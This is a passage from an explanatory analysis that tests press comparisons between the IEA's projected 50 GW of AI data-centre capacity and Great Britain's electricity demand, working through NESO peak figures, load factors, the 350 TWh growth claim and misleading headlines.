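Because the peak depends on the weather, NESO also estimates what demand would have been in average conditions for the time of year, based on 30 years of records. This weather-corrected peak was 44.2 GW, on 9 January, slightly higher than in other recent winters. It was about 3 GW below the measured peak, a bigger gap than the one between the measured peak and 50 GW. The weather in a given winter could therefore move Britain's peak further below the campuses' total or up to it. Before last winter, NESO estimated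 a roughly 5% chance that demand would exceed 48 GW on at least one day.

The IET says that 50 GW would be 5 GW more than the country's current peak, which implies a third figure of 45 GW. This lies between NESO's two values and may be rounded or come from an earlier winter.

Peak demand normally falls between the first week of December and the first week of February, and never at a weekend or in the Christmas fortnight. NESO treats 17:00 to 19:30 as the peak period in its analysis of trade with neighbouring countries. During those hours it is dark, many people are at home cooking, and many shops and offices are still open. Some customers now pay less if they use electricity at other times, which lowers the peak a little.

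Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom but not of Great Britain. Its electricity system is separate, and it shares a wholesale market with the Republic of Ireland. The 500 MW Moyle cable links it to Scotland, and NESO treats power sent to Northern Ireland as an export, just like power sent to France. Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK's population, so peak demand for the whole UK would probably be only 1 or 2 GW higher than Great Britain's.

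### Electricity from local generators

The 47.3 GW is what NESO calls National Demand, which excludes the power that customers get from generators on their local networks. These generators include small wind farms, solar panels, batteries, and plants that produce both heat and electricity. NESO usually can't measure their output directly and sees it only as lower demand on the transmission network. If a town uses 100 MW and local generators supply 20 MW of it, NESO measures 80 MW. The other sources reduce the measured winter peak, but solar panels barely affect it because it comes after dark.

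To check whether the country will have enough supply, NESO uses average cold spell peak demand, which includes the demand that local generators meet. NESO simulates 30,000 winters with different weather, finds the highest demand in each and takes the median, so about half of all winters should exceed it. NESO's *Winter Outlook 2026/27* (2026) explains that this peak differs from peak demand on the transmission network partly because of local generation and partly because some customers cut their use when supplies are tight.

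NESO gives the surplus of supply that it expects each winter both in gigawatts and as a percentage of this peak, so dividing one by the other gives the peak itself. NESO's *Winter Outlook 2025/26* (2025) has a surplus of 6.1 GW, or 10.0%:

implied peak = 6.1 GW ÷ 0.10 = 61 GW

This result appears to include some reserve, the spare supply that NESO holds in case a power station fails or its own forecast is wrong. NESO expected 67 GW of supply to be reliably available, and it defines the surplus as what remains after both peak demand and reserve. Subtracting the 6.1 GW surplus from 67 GW leaves 60.9 GW for peak demand and reserve together. The reserve must cover at least the loss of the largest single source of supply, and some undersea cables to other countries carry 1.4 GW. Peak demand without reserve is therefore probably just under 60 GW.

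The same calculation gives 59 GW for the winter of 2024/25 and 62 GW for the current winter. The current figure is based on the surplus of 5.9 GW, or about 9.5%, in NESO's *Winter Watch* (2026). Rounding could account for part of the rise, but NESO expects peak demand to increase this winter.

| Measure of Great Britain's peak | Peak (GW) | 50 GW as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather-corrected, winter 2025/26 | 44.2 | 113% |
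| Implied by the IET | 45 | 111% |
| Measured National Demand, winter 2025/26 | 47.3 | 106% |
| Including local generation and reserve, winter 2025/26 | About 61 | 82% |
| Including local generation and reserve, winter 2026/27 | About 62 | 81% |

The figure of around 60 GW is more comparable with the IEA's 50 GW, because projected capacity includes power from a gas plant on a campus's own site. If a campus got all its power from its own turbines, a grid operator that measured demand as NESO does would record none of that demand, but the campus would still count in full towards the 50 GW.

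National Demand also excludes exports. Strong winds on 5 January allowed Britain to export power during the peak, so the transmission network carried more than 47.3 GW. The three cables to Ireland and Northern Ireland can carry 1.5 GW in total. With exports included, the load on the network may have been very close to 50 GW, but that total would include power used outside Britain.

### Why peak demand suits the comparison

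Press reports on the Outlook give no reason for the choice of Great Britain, so the case for the comparison rests on its logic.

The campuses' capacity and Britain's peak demand are both maximums, measured in gigawatts. Comparing the capacity with Britain's average demand or total supply capacity would not be like for like. The campuses' 50 GW is almost 50% more than Britain's average demand of about 34 GW, and less than half of the 127 GW total capacity of its power stations, batteries and import cables.

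Grid operators also have to plan for the peak, which requires much more capacity than they can rely on. Of the 127 GW that could in theory supply Britain last winter, NESO counted on only 67 GW, because some power stations break down and the wind doesn't always blow. NESO counts 28 GW of wind farms as 3.9 GW of reliable supply.

At the same ratio, another 50 GW of peak demand would require a little over 100 GW of new supply:

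extra supply = 50 GW × 127 ÷ 61 ≈ 104 GW

A system that relied mostly on gas would need less capacity, since gas plants are available more of the time than wind farms. Either way, powering the campuses means building considerably more than 50 GW of power stations.

Eleven campuses of the average size on the IEA's list, about 540 MW each, would use up Britain's entire expected surplus of 5.9 GW this winter if they drew full power at the peak. A single 5 GW campus, the size Meta has suggested for Hyperion, would use up most of it. In practice, NESO would know about a new campus years in advance, so the country would have time to add supply.

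### A year's electricity

Great Britain's electricity demand is at its peak for perhaps half an hour a year, and on a mild summer night it can be less than half as high. AI campuses run more steadily, so 50 GW of them would probably use much more energy in a year than a country with the same peak.

Great Britain uses roughly 300 TWh a year, including losses in the cables and power from local generators. That is an average of 34 GW. The matching peak also has to include local generators, so the load factor is:

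Britain's load factor = 34 GW ÷ 60 GW ≈ 57%

Dividing by 47.3 GW would give 72%, which would be wrong because the annual total would include local generation while the peak excluded it.

At a load factor of 70%, the campuses would use about 307 TWh a year, almost exactly as much as Britain. Their 50 GW of capacity would be less than Britain's peak demand of 60 GW, but they would use more energy per gigawatt over the year.

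The campuses would match Britain's annual electricity use at a load factor of 68%, near the top of the 50% to 70% range that seems reasonable soon after they are complete. At 50%, they would use a little under three quarters as much as Britain, and at 90%, about 30% more. The comparison therefore works fairly well for energy as well as for power, although the IEA's figure concerns only power.

This result depends on the 50 GW being the power for the whole site. If it covers only the computers, adding cooling and electrical losses would bring the campuses' demand to at least 60 GW. That would match Britain's peak demand even when that peak includes demand met by local generators. At a load factor of 70%, the campuses would use over 20% more electricity in a year than Britain does.

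### Many grids and different dates

Great Britain's peak is the whole country's demand at one moment, whereas the 50 GW is the sum of 93 AI factories' separate maximums. Such a sum can be much larger than the demand at any one moment. Great Britain has around 28 million homes. If each home's maximum demand were 5 kW, the total would be 140 GW, about three times the country's measured peak, which also includes offices and factories. The homes never reach that total because people don't all cook, wash and heat water at the same time.

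The gap is smaller for AI campuses because they run steadily and many are busy at the same time. But a campus in Texas needs the most cooling on a summer afternoon, when one in Australia needs relatively little. Some campuses will also be between training jobs or waiting for new chips. The combined peak of all 93 will therefore be less than 50 GW, and no single grid operator will have to supply it all, since the campuses are on many different grids.

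Most of the 50 GW is probably in the United States, which has several grids. Texas might have been a more useful comparison than Britain, since so many of the large campuses are there. The projected capacity of all 93 AI factories equals nearly 60% of the Texas grid's record peak of 85 GW. The Stargate campus in Abilene, at 1,154 MW including cooling, equals about 1.4%.

A large campus can still be a serious problem for the local network. Spreading 50 GW over many grids doesn't help if the substation nearest a campus has no spare capacity, and a city whose demand is 500 MW would have to double its supply to accommodate one average campus. The comparison with Britain gives a sense of the worldwide total but little indication of where the shortages will be.

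NESO measured Britain's peak in January 2026, while the 50 GW includes buildings that may not open until the 2030s. If the campuses have 25 to 40 GW in place by the end of 2030, that will equal 53% to 85% of the January 2026 peak. Britain's peak will probably be higher by then, as more people buy electric cars and heat pumps, so the percentages would be lower against the 2030 peak.

AI campuses that used as much electricity as Britain could still emit a good deal more carbon dioxide, because emissions depend on how the electricity is generated. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024. According to Kitson, the IEA expects that by 2030 coal will supply nearly half the electricity for AI data centres in China, gas about 60% for data centres in the United States, and renewables around 70% in the EU. Worldwide, the agency expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% while their electricity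 use doubles, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%.

### The extra 350 TWh a year

The press also compares the growth in data centres' annual electricity use with Britain's total use. According to these reports, data centres (or AI data centres, depending on the report) will need an extra 350 TWh a year by 2030, which is more than Britain uses. The claim is correct, since 350 TWh a year is an average of 40 GW, around 17% more than Britain's average of about 34 GW.

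Skai.gr takes the comparison from The Guardian. InternetUA's *Викиди вуглецю від дата-центрів для ШІ зростуть на 70% до 2030 року* (2026) does so indirectly, through another Ukrainian site that it credits for its text. Kommersant cites the Outlook itself for the 350 TWh and doesn't mention Britain. The 350 TWh figure therefore almost certainly comes from the IEA, but the comparison with Britain's annual use may be The Guardian's own.

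InternetUA and Kommersant attribute the 350 TWh to data centres in general, while Skai.gr attributes it only to AI data centres. Skai.gr's version is still more likely to be right, because the IEA's April projections imply that AI-focused data centres will add about 310 TWh between 2025 and 2030, close to the November figure. A translator could easily have dropped "AI" from a sentence about AI data centres.

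It is also unclear whether the original comparison was with Great Britain or the United Kingdom, because the everyday Ukrainian name for the UK translates as "Great Britain", and many Greeks use their equivalent the same way. The difference hardly affects the result, because Northern Ireland adds only about 3% to annual consumption.

The 350 TWh and the 50 GW can't be calculated from each other, because the 350 TWh covers only growth by 2030 and includes AI sites that aren't among the 93.

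### The 140 proposed British data centres

The claim that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 GW is about Britain's grid. The IET gives no source for the claim, and readers could mistake it for an IEA figure because it appears in an article on the IEA's April report. It most likely comes from Ofgem's figures on projects waiting for a grid connection.

If the 140 schemes are an earlier count of the queue that had reached 315 projects and 73 GW by July, the number of projects more than doubled while the power they requested rose by slightly less than half. The average request would have fallen from about 360 MW to 230 MW, so the newer projects would mostly be smaller.

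The comparison with peak demand is more relevant here than for the IEA's list, because all 140 schemes would connect to the same national system. Their 50 GW would exceed the measured peak of 47.3 GW by 2.7 GW, not by the 5 GW the IET gives. If all 140 ran at full power on a January evening, the peak would roughly double to about 97 GW. That is extremely unlikely. Only about 2 GW of data centres have connections so far, and NESO's figures imply that the national peak will rise by about 1 GW this winter.

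### Headlines about "adding" a Great Britain

Morales's headline has AI data centres doubling their power demand by 2030 and "adding an entire Great Britain to energy strain". Udinmwen (2026), in *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, an alternative title for the TechRadar article, has them adding "another Great Britain to the grid". Neither headline specifies whether a Great Britain is a peak in gigawatts or a year's use in terawatt-hours, and the answer depends on which of the IEA's figures it refers to:

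| Figure | Amount | Number of Great Britains |
|---|---|---|
| Growth if AI-focused data centres doubled their 2025 use | 155 TWh a year | 0.5 |
| Extra use by AI data centres by 2030 | 350 TWh a year | 1.2 |
| Growth of all data centres, from 485 to about 1,000 TWh | 515 TWh a year | 1.7 |
| Projected capacity of the 93 campuses | 50 GW | 1.06 |

The first three rows use annual consumption of 300 TWh, and the last uses the measured peak of 47.3 GW.

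The headlines combine two of these rows. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* makes clear that the doubling applies to data centres of all kinds. If AI data centres only doubled their consumption, they would add about half of Great Britain's annual use. They would have to more than triple their consumption to add 350 TWh. A headline could separate the figures by saying that data centres will double their electricity use by 2030, and that AI alone will add more than Great Britain uses in a year.

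Some of the 50 GW already exists, and grids already carry its load, so "adding" is also the wrong word. If the 93 campuses have 15 GW in place at the end of 2026, the remaining 35 GW equals about three quarters of Britain's measured peak. Some of the new campuses will run on their own gas plants, so the load added to grids will be less than 35 GW.

The headlines on the TechRadar article also give different spending figures, one an extra $4 trillion and another a $32 trillion infrastructure boom. The smaller figure is close to the $3.9 trillion that the IEA expected data centres to need between 2026 and 2030. At the agency's price for advanced AI sites, $32 trillion would buy 640 to 800 GW of data centres, at least 13 times the capacity of the 93 campuses. The larger figure must therefore cover a much longer period or a much wider range of investment.
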